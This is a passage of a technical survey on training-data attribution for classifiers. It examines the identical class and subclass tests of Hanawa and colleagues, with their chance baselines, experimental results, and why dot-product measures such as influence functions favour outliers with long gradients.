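| Grad-Dot | Which example would raise confidence most if training took one more step on it? | Yes | No | One gradient per training example |
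| Grad-Cos | Which example would push the parameters in the most similar direction? | Yes | Yes | One gradient per training example |
| TracIn | Which example lowered the test loss most when training used it? | Yes | No | One gradient per training example at each checkpoint |
| Influence function | Which example's removal would raise the test loss most? | Yes | No | Gradients, and an equation with the Hessian for each test input |
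| Relative influence | Which example's removal would raise the test loss most for its general effect? | Yes | Yes | As for influence functions, with a further calculation for each training example |
| Fisher kernel | Which gradient matches the test gradient best after rescaling by the Fisher matrix? | Yes | No | Gradients and the inverse of the Fisher matrix |
| Representer points | Which example adds most to the class score of a retrained last layer? | Yes | No | Retraining the last layer once |
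| DualView (DualDA) | Which example adds most to the class score of a support vector machine? | Yes | No | Fitting the support vector machine once |
| Datamodels | Which example raises the output most, on average, when a random training subset includes it? | Only in training the networks | Compares no vectors | Training a very large number of networks |
| TRAK | As for datamodels | Yes | No | Training several networks, and one gradient per example for each |
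| SOURCE | How would removing the example change the loss at the end of a training run? | Yes | No | Gradients and approximate Hessians for several segments of training |
| MAGIC | How would a small change in the example's weight alter the result of this training run? | Yes | No | Repeating the run and working backwards through it for each test input |

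## What it means for an example to belong to the same class

A relevance measure ranks the whole training set, so the top example used to explain the prediction "cat" can be a photograph of a dog. Hanawa and colleagues regard such an explanation as nonsensical and designed two tests to detect it. The identical class test uses the classes that the network learned to tell apart, while the identical subclass test uses finer groups within them, such as the cats and frogs in a class called "animal".

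### The label that has to match

For a test input with top example $\bar{z} = (\bar{x}, \bar{y})$, the identical class test requires

$$\bar{y} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}}.$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the training label of the top example and $\hat{y}_{\text{test}}$ is the predicted label of the test input. The formula uses neither the test input's true label nor the two images. Hanawa and colleagues apply the check to many test inputs and report the share that pass as the success rate.

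The table works through six cases in which the test input is a photograph of a cat.

| Predicted label | Picture in the top example | Training label of the top example | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | cat | cat | Pass |
| cat | dog | dog | Fail |
| dog | dog | dog | Pass |
| dog | cat | cat | Fail |
| cat | dog | cat (an error) | Pass |
| cat | cat | dog (an error) | Fail |

When the network mistakes the cat for a dog, a training photograph of a dog counts as the same class, because the explanation concerns the network's answer. A photograph of another cat does not count, even though the test photograph shows a cat. The same rule applies to the leopard that the network took for a cheetah.

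The last two rows involve errors in the training data. A dog mislabelled "cat" passes, although a user will probably think the explanation is broken. A cat mislabelled "dog" fails, even if it is almost identical to the test input. The formula checks only the image's training label, so it doesn't fully capture the idea behind it. According to Tohoku University's Japanese press release about the study, *説明可能な AI は本当に適切な根拠を示せているのか* (2021), the basis for predicting "cat" should be an image of a cat.

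Later researchers have not always been as specific about which label should match. Yolcu and colleagues let a program explain either the correct class or the class the network predicted, and they used the predicted class in their own experiments. In the sample code for quanda, a software toolkit for testing attribution methods, Bareeva and colleagues supply the predicted label to both the relevance measure and the check, but their written description of the test refers to the "correct class".

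The choice between the predicted label and the true label matters only when the classifier is wrong, but some classifiers are wrong often. Hanawa and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and it classified 72% of test images correctly. A measure that always returned an example with the predicted label would score 100% on the identical class test, but only 72% if a researcher checked the same examples against the true labels. For their logistic regression on the same photographs, which was right only 35% of the time, the score would fall to 35%. The classifiers' errors alone would cause these drops.

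A researcher could also give the measure the true label from the start. The explanation would then concern why the network might classify the image as a cat, even if it predicted "dog". This is reasonable to investigate, but the results are not comparable with those of the original test.

### Matching the original class after a merge

A program can always pass the identical class test without comparing any images. It can give a score of 1 to every training example with the predicted label and 0 to all the others, then pick at random among those with a score of 1. This label lookup would show an arbitrary cat for every "cat" prediction.

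The identical subclass test is harder to pass in this way. It involves five steps:

1. Keep a copy of the original training labels, such as the ten classes of CIFAR-10.
2. Assign each original class at random to one of two new classes, A or B.
3. Train a network to predict only A or B.
4. Find the top example for each test input that the network classifies correctly as A or B.
5. Check whether the top example and the test input have the same original class.

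If $s(z)$ is the original class of an example, the requirement is

$$s(\bar{z}) = s(z_{\text{test}}), \qquad \text{given that } \hat{y}_{\text{test}} = y_{\text{test}}.$$

The network no longer predicts an original class, so the check has to use the true one. quanda's *Benchmarks Tutorial* describes the same comparison.

Hanawa and colleagues use only correct predictions because a match is meaningless when the prediction is wrong. If all cats are labelled A and the network predicts B for a cat, no training example can have both the predicted label and the original class "cat".

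A faithful measure can fail the test even when the network's prediction is correct. Suppose that cats and dogs both belong to A, and that the network responds to one unusual cat much as it does to dogs. It correctly predicts A, and a training photograph of a dog would reflect how it reached that prediction, but the photograph would fail the test because it doesn't show a cat. When ten classes are randomly merged into two groups of five, any two particular classes end up together with probability 4/9. If a network tends to confuse cats with dogs, a faithful measure could therefore lose points in almost half of all possible merges.

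Hanawa and colleagues introduce the test by merging classes into natural groups, animals and vehicles, but in their experiments they merge classes at random. They argue that any taxonomy would favour the measures that suit it. With random groups, cats might share a class with trucks and ships. Yolcu and colleagues add that the members of a random group have no meaning in common, so the original class is the obvious place to look for a relevant example.

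Random merging probably also affects what the network learns. To separate animals from vehicles, it might need only a few general features, such as fur and wheels. If A contains cats and trucks while B contains dogs and cars, those features don't separate the two classes, so the network is more likely to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs and trucks from cars.

quanda also lets users choose the groups themselves. In one experiment, Bareeva and colleagues merged the different kinds of cat in Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs, into one class and the different kinds of dog into another. The top example then had to show the same kind of cat or dog as the test input. This is a more demanding match because the merged groups look alike, and a network has little need to distinguish them once they share a label. Results from this version and from random merging therefore measure somewhat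 different abilities.

The test assumes that the network develops separate mechanisms for the groups within a merged class and that a good measure should reflect them, as Bareeva and colleagues state. If the network instead treated every member of A alike, a faithful measure would have no basis for choosing a cat over a truck. A comparison of raw pixels could still find another cat, since it doesn't use the network, so Hanawa and colleagues are not quite right that any explanation would fail in this case. The test could then score a measure that ignores the model above one that describes it accurately.

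To check the assumption, Hanawa and colleagues plotted the activations from all hidden layers using UMAP, a method that maps long vectors to points on a plane, keeping similar vectors close together where possible. The original classes formed fairly clear clusters on the MNIST (handwritten digits) and TREC (questions sorted by type) datasets. On CIFAR-10 and AGNews (news articles), the clusters had no distinct boundaries. They conclude that the networks capture the subclasses, though perhaps imperfectly.

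These plots support the test less strongly for photographs and news articles than for digits and questions. If a measure fails on CIFAR-10, the measure may be at fault, or the network may not fully separate the original classes. Even clear clusters leave some doubt, because activations in a network's early layers still resemble the input. Two photographs of cats can produce similar activations there whether or not the later layers use that similarity to predict A or B.

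The training procedure may also have helped. Hanawa and colleagues first trained their CIFAR-10 networks on the full training set and then on a random sample of 5,000 images, because accuracy dropped significantly without the first stage. They do not say whether the first stage for the subclass test used the original or the merged labels. If it used the original labels, the networks learned to separate the ten classes directly and may have kept much of that ability.

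### Chance rates and longer lists

A success rate is hard to interpret without the rate expected by chance. If the training set has $C$ classes of equal size, a random training example has the predicted label with probability $1/C$. In the subclass test, it has the test input's original class with the same probability. For ten classes, both rates are 0.1.

A more useful baseline for the subclass test is the label lookup, which knows only whether an example belongs to A or B. If each merged class contains half of the original classes, a random example from the correct half has the right original class with probability $1/(C/2) = 2/C$. For ten classes, this is 0.2. An uneven merge gives the same average as long as the test inputs are spread evenly over the original classes. With three classes in A and seven in B, for instance, the rate is

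$$\frac{3}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{3} + \frac{7}{10}\cdot\frac{1}{7} = 0.2.$$

Hanawa and colleagues tested a score close to a label lookup. It used only the differences between the network's output probabilities and the labels, without comparing the inputs. Its success rate in the subclass test was around chance.

Their six datasets have different numbers of classes, so the same success rate can be good on one dataset and poor on another. The rates below assume classes of equal size.

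| Dataset | Inputs | Classes | Random choice, either test | Label lookup, subclass test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Segment | Tables of image features | 7 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| TREC | Questions | 6 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| AGNews | News articles | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Vehicle | Tables of vehicle features | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

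Hanawa and colleagues call both tests minimal requirements and advise against using measures that fail them, but they never set a success rate that counts as passing. In their detailed tables, they highlight rates above 0.5, although the label lookup would achieve at least 0.5 in the subclass test on AGNews and Vehicle. They also average each measure's results over the datasets, which combines results with different baselines.

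The authors also define stricter versions for explanations that show several examples, on the grounds that more evidence can make users more confident in an answer. In the top-$k$ identical class test, every one of the $k$ highest-scoring examples must have the predicted label:

$$\bar{y}^{\,j} = \hat{y}_{\text{test}} \quad \text{for all } j \in \{1, \dots, k\}.$$

The top-$k$ identical subclass test requires all $k$ examples to share the test input's original class. Hanawa and colleagues used $k = 10$.

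With ten equal classes and a large training set, ten random examples would all match the test example's class about once in ten billion attempts. The label lookup would pass the top-10 class test every time, but the top-10 subclass test only about once in ten million attempts.

A low success rate on the top-10 versions can be misleading because a list with nine matches fails just as a list with none does. If each example had a 0.9 probability of matching, independently of the others, all ten would match in only 35% of lists, even though nine in ten examples would have the right class on average.

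### The argument for requiring the same class

Hanawa and colleagues base the same-class requirement on plausibility, particularly their claim that explanations that look broken drive users away from accurate models. For example, showing a dog to explain a prediction of "cat" suggests that the model is making a mistake even when the prediction is right.

Hanawa and colleagues base the claim about users on *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), which they cite for the finding that people tend to ignore an algorithm if it makes errors. That finding concerns errors by the algorithm itself, whereas the dog photograph is an error in the explanation of a correct answer. Hanawa and colleagues assume that people react to both kinds of error in the same way, but they did not test this with users.

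The assumption seems most reasonable when users can't judge the answer for themselves. In an example from Tohoku University, a program identifies a bird as a lapwing. Someone who has never heard of lapwings has little reason to accept the name alone, but a similar photograph labeled "lapwing" may persuade them. If the photograph were labeled as some other bird, they would have good reason to doubt the answer. Someone looking at an ordinary photograph of a cat can see that "cat" is right, so if the example had a different label, they might blame the explanation and continue to trust the classifier.

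A simpler argument also applies, and it does not depend on how people react. The explanation takes the form "this is a cat because similar images were also cats", which is false if the top example is labeled "dog". Any program that explains predictions this way needs examples that make the explanation true.

This second argument applies only to explanations by similarity. An influence function supports a different kind of claim, such as "without this training example, the network would be less confident that this is a cat". That claim can be true of a training image of a dog, much as Koh and Liang found that some dog images helped a network classify an image of a fish. A measure could therefore predict the results of leave-one-out retraining perfectly and still fail the identical class test.

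Bareeva and colleagues give a reason that might extend the same-class requirement to influence. They say the test rests on the intuition that training examples of the same class are more likely than examples of other classes to help the model make a correct decision. This may well be true on average, but the test uses only the highest-scoring training example for each test input, which can be an exception. The intuition is also about correct decisions, so it is unclear how it applies when the predicted label is wrong.

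Developers who only want to avoid explanations that look broken can restrict the search to training examples with the predicted label, which is easier than choosing a better measure. Every measure would then pass the identical class test, and no user would see an example labelled "dog" offered as the reason for "cat". But the restriction would also hide cases in which the network does treat a dog as the closest match, which might have warned the user that the prediction was doubtful. A measure that chose badly among the remaining examples would still do badly in the subclass test.

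### Objections to the requirement

Examples from another class can be informative. A user may want to know why the network answered "cheetah" and not "leopard". The most useful display could be a training cheetah next to a training leopard that the network found almost as similar to the input, since the pair would show which differences mattered. A program that shows only examples from the predicted class cannot provide this comparison.

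Hanawa and colleagues answer by limiting their tests to explanation by similarity. They leave the evaluation of counter-examples, which show how a prediction could change, to future work. With this limit, the requirement holds for explanations by similarity, but the identical class test can't rank all attribution methods on one scale.

Some measures can provide contrasting examples and still pass the test. With DualView, for example, a program could show the strongest supporting example for "cheetah" and then the strongest opposing one. The test checks only the first, so a leopard in the second position would not affect the result. The display would also have to make clear which photograph supports "cheetah" and which opposes it.

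If a network labels a cat "animal", a training photograph of a frog with the same label is arguably good evidence for the prediction, since frogs are animals too. Hanawa and colleagues accept that the frog would satisfy some users, perhaps because cats and frogs both have eyes. But they argue that developers can't expect every user to have the same taxonomy in mind, and that only an example from the same subclass (here, another cat) will be plausible to everyone.

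The same reasoning could justify dividing classes ever more finely. A cat breeder might object to a Siamese as the explanation for a Persian, and someone else might object to a kitten as the explanation for an adult cat. The test goes no finer than the original classes because the dataset has labels for them, but they may not be the classes users care about.

The requirement is easier to defend in the experiments, where classes are merged at random, than in ordinary use. If cats and trucks both belong to a meaningless class A, almost nobody would accept a truck as the reason a cat was assigned to A. But most classifiers have meaningful classes, whose members usually share something the user can recognise. A measure that does poorly with random groups might therefore still give acceptable explanations for a class such as "animal". The frog could even be the more faithful choice if the network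 recognises animals by a feature the cat and the frog share.

**Classes can overlap.** Both tests treat a match as all or nothing, which makes sense only if each example belongs to exactly one class. AGNews sorts news articles into four classes, including business and science/technology. One headline in the data, "some people not eligible to get in on google ipo", is labeled science/technology, although a company's first sale of shares is also business news. If the network predicted that label and the top example was a business article about the same sale, the explanation would fail despite being highly relevant, while a less relevant science/technology article about a new gadget would pass.

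Nested classes cause a similar problem. If a dataset has separate labels for "dog" and "spaniel", a training photograph labelled "spaniel" fails as an explanation for the prediction "dog", even though every spaniel is a dog. The subclass test handles only nesting in which each example belongs to exactly one original class and each original class belongs to exactly one merged class.

In multi-label classification, an image can have several labels at once, such as "cat" and "sofa". Hanawa and colleagues studied only classifiers that choose a single label, so their definition doesn't specify which labels should match. A strict rule would require the top example to have all the same labels as the prediction, while a loose one would accept any label in common. Explaining one label at a time stays closest to the original test. An example then passes as an explanation for "cat" if "cat" is among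 its training labels. The chance rate for each label would be the share of training examples that have it, so a measure could score well on common labels without doing better than chance.

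## Experiments on whether the chosen example has the same class

Hanawa and colleagues ran both tests on 14 relevance measures and concluded that Grad-Cos, the cosine similarity of loss gradients, is the best choice for explanation by similarity. Grad-Cos almost always chose an example with the predicted label, but it did not always score highest on individual classifiers, especially in the subclass test. Most of the classifiers were very small.

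### The classifiers and the procedure

For each of the six datasets, Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, and a small neural network. The image network had six convolutional layers with 16 channels each. The text network was a two-layer Bi-LSTM, which reads a sentence word by word in both directions, and the network for tabular data had three layers. For CIFAR-10 they also trained MobileNetV2, a standard compact image classifier, for a total of 13 classifiers. The accuracies below are for the classifiers in the class test.

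| Dataset | Training examples | Neural network | Parameters | Network accuracy | Logistic regression accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5,500 | Convolutional | 12,000 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | Convolutional | 12,000 | 0.72 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 0.89 | As above |
| TREC | 2,726 | Bi-LSTM | 20,000 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| AGNews | 6,000 | Bi-LSTM | 27,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
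| Vehicle | 423 | Three-layer | 1,000 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Segment | 924 | Three-layer | 1,000 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

They repeated the procedure ten times for each classifier and test. Each time, they trained the classifier on a random subset of the training data, drew 500 test inputs, and scored every training example in the subset against each test input. The success rates below are averages over the ten repetitions.

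Grad-Cos and Grad-Dot ran on all 13 classifiers, but measures that compare embeddings need hidden layers, so they ran only on the seven neural networks. Influence functions, relative influence and the Fisher kernel ran on every classifier except MobileNetV2.

### Average success rates

The table gives the averages that Hanawa and colleagues report for most of their measures.

| Measure | Classifiers | Class test | Subclass test |
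|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Cos | 13 | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine, last layer | 7 | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Distance, last layer | 7 | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine, all layers | 7 | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Relative influence | 12 | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 13 | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Distance, raw inputs | 13 | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Dot product, last layer | 7 | 0.579 | 0.284 |
| Influence function | 12 | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Fisher kernel | 12 | 0.226 | 0.180 |

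If the classes were equal in size, a random choice would average about 0.17 in either test over the 12 classifiers used for influence functions. A label lookup, which picks any example with the predicted label, would average about 0.34 in the subclass test. The Fisher kernel was therefore close to random choice in both tests. Influence functions did better than random choice in the class test but worse than a label lookup in the subclass test.

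Some of the choices for news headlines illustrate these rates. The AGNews network correctly labelled "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" as world news. Grad-Cos chose a headline about a poll in which Bush led Kerry, also labelled world news. A cosine comparison of raw inputs chose the same headline without using the network. Last-layer cosine chose a story about a hurricane approaching Florida, labelled science/technology. The influence function chose a story about the death of a Greek judo athlete, labelled sports, and chose the same story for a headline about IBM hiring workers.

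A chosen example can also pass the class test but explain very little to a reader. For the headline about who could buy shares in Google, last-layer cosine chose "breakthrough in hydrogen fuel research", which passes because both headlines have the label science/technology.

### Results for individual classifiers

The next table gives the results for the seven neural networks. Each cell shows the success rate in the class test, then in the subclass test.

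| Network | Grad-Cos | Cosine, last layer | Cosine, all layers | Relative influence | Cosine, raw inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.99 / 0.97 | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.82 / 0.70 | 0.94 / 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.99 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.33 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.12 / 0.15 | 0.29 / 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 | 0.99 / 0.54 | 1.00 / 0.32 | 0.97 / 0.71 | Not run | 0.30 / 0.29 |
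| TREC, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 / 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.75 | 0.90 / 0.77 | 0.99 / 0.72 | 0.73 / 0.82 |
| AGNews, Bi-LSTM | 1.00 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.54 | 0.84 / 0.59 | 1.00 / 0.56 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Vehicle, three-layer | 1.00 / 0.82 | 0.74 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 0.86 | 0.66 / 0.68 |
| Segment, three-layer | 0.97 / 0.81 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.62 | 0.91 / 0.92 |

Grad-Cos had the highest rate of choosing an example from the predicted class, or tied for it, on 12 of the 13 classifiers. The exception was MobileNetV2, the network most like one a developer might use, where last-layer cosine scored 1.00 and Grad-Cos 0.99. Embeddings did worse when the network was less accurate. Last-layer cosine matched the predicted label 97% to 100% of the time on the three networks with an accuracy of at least 0.89, and 74% to 89% of the time on the other four. Grad-Cos may therefore have little advantage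 in this test when a classifier is accurate, although seven networks on six datasets are too few to be sure.

In the subclass test, Grad-Cos had the highest rate of the 14 measures on only five of the 13 classifiers. All-layer cosine had a higher rate than Grad-Cos on both CIFAR-10 networks, with 0.50 to 0.43 on the small one and 0.71 to 0.54 on MobileNetV2. The smaller gap is about twice the typical variation between repetitions, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

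Grad-Cos has a higher published average than all-layer cosine partly because the two averages cover different classifiers. The Grad-Cos average includes six logistic regressions, and Grad-Cos did very well on several of them. On the seven networks tested with both measures, all-layer cosine averages about 0.74 and Grad-Cos about 0.72. Hanawa and colleagues still advise against all-layer cosine because, on some datasets, it ranked the training examples similarly for trained and untrained networks.

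The averages for relative influence combine very good and very bad results. On CIFAR-10, it scored 0.12 and 0.13 in the class test, where a random choice would score 0.10, and 0.15 and 0.09 in the subclass test, where a label lookup would be expected to score 0.20. Without CIFAR-10, its class-test average rises from 0.78 to 0.91. It beat Grad-Cos in the subclass test on both Vehicle classifiers and on the logistic regression for AGNews.

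The formulas for relative influence and Grad-Cos differ only in the Hessian factor. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) notes that the two measures produce similar rankings when the damping constant is large. The poor results on CIFAR-10 may therefore depend on how the Hessian is approximated as well as on relative influence itself.

Influence functions chose an example of the same class much more often for logistic regression than for neural networks. Their class-test rate averaged 0.53 over the six logistic regressions, with a high of 0.86 on TREC, and 0.21 over the six small networks, barely above random choice. The derivation of influence functions suits logistic regression better because its loss has no separate local minima where training could end up.

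Hanawa and colleagues did not compare the scores with leave-one-out retraining, so these low rates do not show that the influence estimates were wrong.

Hanawa and colleagues also tried a normalized version of the Fisher kernel, which divides by the lengths of the rescaled gradients, as Grad-Cos does with ordinary gradients. This raised the class-test average over the 12 classifiers from 0.23 to about 0.96, and the subclass average from 0.18 to about 0.71. Both versions use the same Fisher matrix, so the original measure's failure is weak evidence about whether that matrix is useful for finding similar examples.

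In the subclass test, cosine similarity between raw inputs averaged about 0.64 over the seven networks, roughly the same as last-layer cosine at about 0.63. On TREC it scored 0.82, slightly above Grad-Cos. Handwritten digits of the same kind look alike, and questions of the same type often share words, so a program can find the right original class without examining the network.

High subclass rates on MNIST, TREC and Segment are therefore weak evidence that a measure reflects what the network learned. Results on CIFAR-10 and AGNews are more informative because raw inputs do badly on them. But these are the two datasets on which the networks' activations showed no distinct boundaries between the original classes, so a low rate there may not mean the measure is poor.

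### When all ten examples must match

In the top-10 class test, Grad-Cos scored 0.92 on both CIFAR-10 networks. Last-layer cosine scored 0.33 on the small network but 0.98 on MobileNetV2. If the only aim is to match the predicted label, last-layer cosine might therefore work slightly better for a program that shows several examples for an accurate network.

In the top-10 subclass test, Grad-Cos scored 0.86 on the MNIST network but only 0.37 on TREC, 0.06 on MobileNetV2, 0.04 on the AGNews network and 0.01 on the small CIFAR-10 network. All-layer cosine scored highest on CIFAR-10 when only the top example counted, but in the top-10 test it scored just 0.16 on MobileNetV2 and 0.02 on the small network.

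These rates are low partly because the test requires all ten examples to match. If each example matched independently with a probability of 0.43, the rate for Grad-Cos's top example on the small CIFAR-10 network, all ten would match in about 0.02% of lists. The observed rate is higher, at about 1%, so the matches must be concentrated on some of the test inputs. A user would still see a mixture of original classes in almost every list of ten.

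### How far the results apply

Twelve of the 13 classifiers had between 76 and about 31,000 parameters. The text networks represented each word with just 16 numbers and, unlike most modern text classifiers, had no prior training on other text. No dataset had more than ten classes, and matching the class would be harder with hundreds of similar classes.

The training sets were small too. A random sample of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images contains about 500 of each class, compared with 5,000 in the full training set. A larger set would contain more close matches, but also more unusual examples that might score highly for the wrong reasons. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

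Hanawa and colleagues tested only one larger network, MobileNetV2, and report no results on it for three of the gradient measures. They also did not test TracIn, TRAK or datamodels. Their results support preferring Grad-Cos to Grad-Dot on small classifiers, but are much weaker evidence for preferring Grad-Cos to embeddings on a large, accurate one.

### Label matching in larger models

Some recent work on modern image classifiers shows individual cases without reporting success rates. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares the ten training images that Grad-Cos and influence functions rank highest for one test image. Grad-Cos chose visually similar images, while influence functions often chose outliers or high-loss images, which agrees with the earlier results.

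*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports more favourable results. Its experiments include ResNet50 and ViT-B/16, two widely used image networks with tens of millions of parameters. For a test photograph labelled "samosa", the training images that the influence function ranked as most helpful were also samosas, with the same triangular shape and golden-brown colour. Influence functions can therefore choose plausible examples in large networks, but a few selected cases don't show how often they do.

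*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports how often the top training example belonged to the same category as the test example. The study used two language models, Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, each with about seven billion parameters. Both were fine-tuned, meaning trained further on a particular task, by training only a small set of added parameters. The categories were five emotions, ten ways of transforming a sentence (Grammars), and ten kinds of arithmetic problem (MathQA).

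The table gives the percentage of matches for Llama2, then for Mistral. LiSSA and DataInf both approximate influence functions. The last row assumes categories of equal size.

| Measure | Emotion | Grammars | MathQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 88.5 / 92.2 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Grad-Dot | 26.7 / 43.8 | 14.0 / 54.0 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
| Influence function (LiSSA) | 27.2 / 43.7 | 15.0 / 54.1 | 98.0 / 94.0 |
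| Influence function (DataInf) | 33.2 / 35.5 | 39.0 / 32.0 | 99.0 / 96.0 |
| Random choice | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Embeddings again beat gradient measures that don't normalize vector length, by a wide margin on Emotion and Grammars and by 1 to 6 percentage points on MathQA. But the results for LiSSA are almost identical to those for Grad-Dot. Li and colleagues attribute this to damping, which can make the inverse Hessian almost proportional to the identity matrix. In that case, the LiSSA results are better evidence about Grad-Dot than about the effect of removing an example.

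Emotion is the closest of the three tasks to ordinary classification, since the model's answer is the category. In the other two, the category describes the kind of problem, and two problems of the same kind usually have different answers. Embedding similarity also did less well on Emotion further down the list. When Li and colleagues looked at as many top-ranked examples as the category contained, only 48% matched for Llama2, compared with 88.5% for the top example alone.

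*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) applies the identical class test to a smaller language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Its measures include LoGra, an influence function that uses compressed gradients, and GTE-Small, a general text-embedding model that compares texts without using the language model being explained. On FLAN, a collection of 66 language tasks, LoGra's top examples came from the same task as the test example 85.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for GTE-Small. On SafeRLHF, where the labels are "safe" and "unsafe", GTE-Small's top examples matched the test example's label more often, 90.6% of the time compared with 83.2% for LoGra.

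LoGra's result on FLAN shows that influence functions do not always match labels badly in larger models. It doesn't contradict the results for Llama2 and Mistral, because GTE-Small's embeddings come from a different model. On SafeRLHF, GTE-Small did best without any information about the model, which is the same problem that arose with raw inputs. *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (2021) controls for this problem by ranking training texts both by embeddings from the fine-tuned classifier and by embeddings from a sentence encoder without that fine-tuning. If both find matches equally often, the matches are little evidence of what the classifier learned.

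The two studies that report success rates for language models did not test Grad-Cos, so they cannot confirm that it ranks first in larger models. They support only the part of the original ranking where a model's own embeddings match labels more often than Grad-Dot does. Yolcu et al. also use both tests on image classifiers, along with tests of other properties.

Matching labels may also be the wrong standard for a language model's training data. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data to examine influence functions, looking at examples relevant to grammar and to factual knowledge. The examples with high influence scores were relevant on average, but did not always have the property under study. A test that accepted only examples with that property would reject some relevant ones.

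## Why some measures pick same-class examples and others do not

Most of the differences in success rates come from the length of the vectors that a measure compares and from whether its score uses the training labels. Hanawa and colleagues explain both effects algebraically. Their algebra also supports the conclusion, which they did not draw, that the identical class test favors any measure that uses labels, however poorly it judges similarity.

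### How a long vector wins a dot product

Grad-Dot, influence functions and the Fisher kernel are all dot products,

$$R(z_{\text{test}}, z_i) = \langle \phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_i \rangle.$$

The vector $\phi_i$ is the loss gradient $g_i$ for Grad-Dot, $H^{-1/2} g_i$ for influence functions, and $I^{-1/2} g_i$ for the Fisher kernel. Splitting the inverse matrix into two equal factors, one for each gradient, leaves the score unchanged.

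A dot product equals the cosine multiplied by both lengths. The length of $\phi_{\text{test}}$ is the same for every training example, so the ranking depends only on $\|\phi_i\| \cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_i)$. Let $a$ be a training example with the predicted label and $b$ an example with another label. Since no cosine exceeds 1, $b$ is certain to score higher than $a$ if

$$\|\phi_a\| < \|\phi_b\| \cos(\phi_{\text{test}}, \phi_b).$$

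When this holds, $b$ ranks above $a$ even if $a$ points in the same direction as the test input. For example, if the cosine for $b$ is 0.05, $b$ ranks higher if its vector is more than 20 times as long as $a$'s.

Suppose that the test vector is (1, 0) and compare two training examples.

| Training example | Vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same class | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.91 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.02 |
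| Other class | (3, 9) | 9.49 | 3 | 0.32 | 85 |

The condition holds because the other-class example's length multiplied by its cosine is 3, which is greater than 0.91. The dot product therefore picks that example, even though its vector points about 72 degrees away from the test vector. Cosine and distance both pick the same-class example.

Hanawa and colleagues found that very few training examples had extremely long vectors on their small CIFAR-10 network, but influence functions, the Fisher kernel and Grad-Dot chose only those examples. The same few images came up for many test inputs, regardless of class. This would explain why some success rates were close to chance. With ten equal classes, a measure that returned the same image for every test input would pass the class test about 10% of the time. Influence functions passed 9% of the time on the MNIST network and 10% on the small CIFAR-10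 network.

Long vectors can also come from the right class. On MobileNetV2, the dot product of last-layer embeddings had a success rate of 1.00 in the class test but 0.22 in the subclass test. One possible explanation is that a few very long embeddings in each merged class have the largest dot product with almost every test input in that class. A training example with such an embedding would share its original class with about one in five of those test inputs, close to the observed rate.

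### Why unusual examples have long gradients

A classifier computes a score $s_c$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_c$ with the softmax function. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each score is

$$r_c = \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial s_c} = p_c - \mathbb{1}[c = y].$$

The term $\mathbb{1}[c = y]$ is 1 for the example's own label and 0 for every other class. The vector $r$ is the residual, the difference between the network's prediction and the label. By the chain rule, the loss gradient is the residual multiplied by the derivatives of the scores with respect to the parameters, so a large residual usually means a large gradient.

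If a two-class classifier gives an example's training label a probability of 0.99, the residual is (-0.01, 0.01). If it gives the label a probability of 0.01, the residual is (-0.99, 0.99), which is 99 times as long. If the two examples are otherwise alike, their loss gradients differ in length by the same factor. The badly fitted example then scores higher than the well-fitted one under Grad-Dot whenever its gradient's cosine with the test gradient is above about 0.01.

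Mislabelled examples have large residuals because the network tends to favour the correct class over the stored label. Outliers often have them too, since the rest of the training data does little to help the network fit them. For influence functions, the squared length has a direct meaning:

$$\|\phi_i\|^2 = g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

An example's influence on itself is an estimate of how much its loss would rise if it were missing from the training set. This influence is large when few other examples support the same answer, so researchers also use it to search for labelling errors.

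In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how much a few such examples dominate. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and used influence functions to find the five most helpful training examples for each of 10,000 test inputs. The 50,000 selections included only 4,869 different examples, and the network assigned their training labels an average probability of 0.511. Using relative influence, which normalizes the vectors, produced about 26,430 different examples, with an average probability of 0.928.

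If gradient length is the problem, Grad-Dot should do worse on accurate classifiers, where most gradients are tiny and a few are long. Hanawa and colleagues report success rates that fit this prediction. In the class test, Grad-Dot averaged 0.91 on the seven classifiers with accuracy of 0.81 or below, and 0.46 on the six with accuracy of 0.86 or above. The two groups also contain different datasets, so accuracy may not be the only cause. But the pattern suggests Grad-Dot would do badly on the highly accurate networks that developers now use.

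### Repairing the measures

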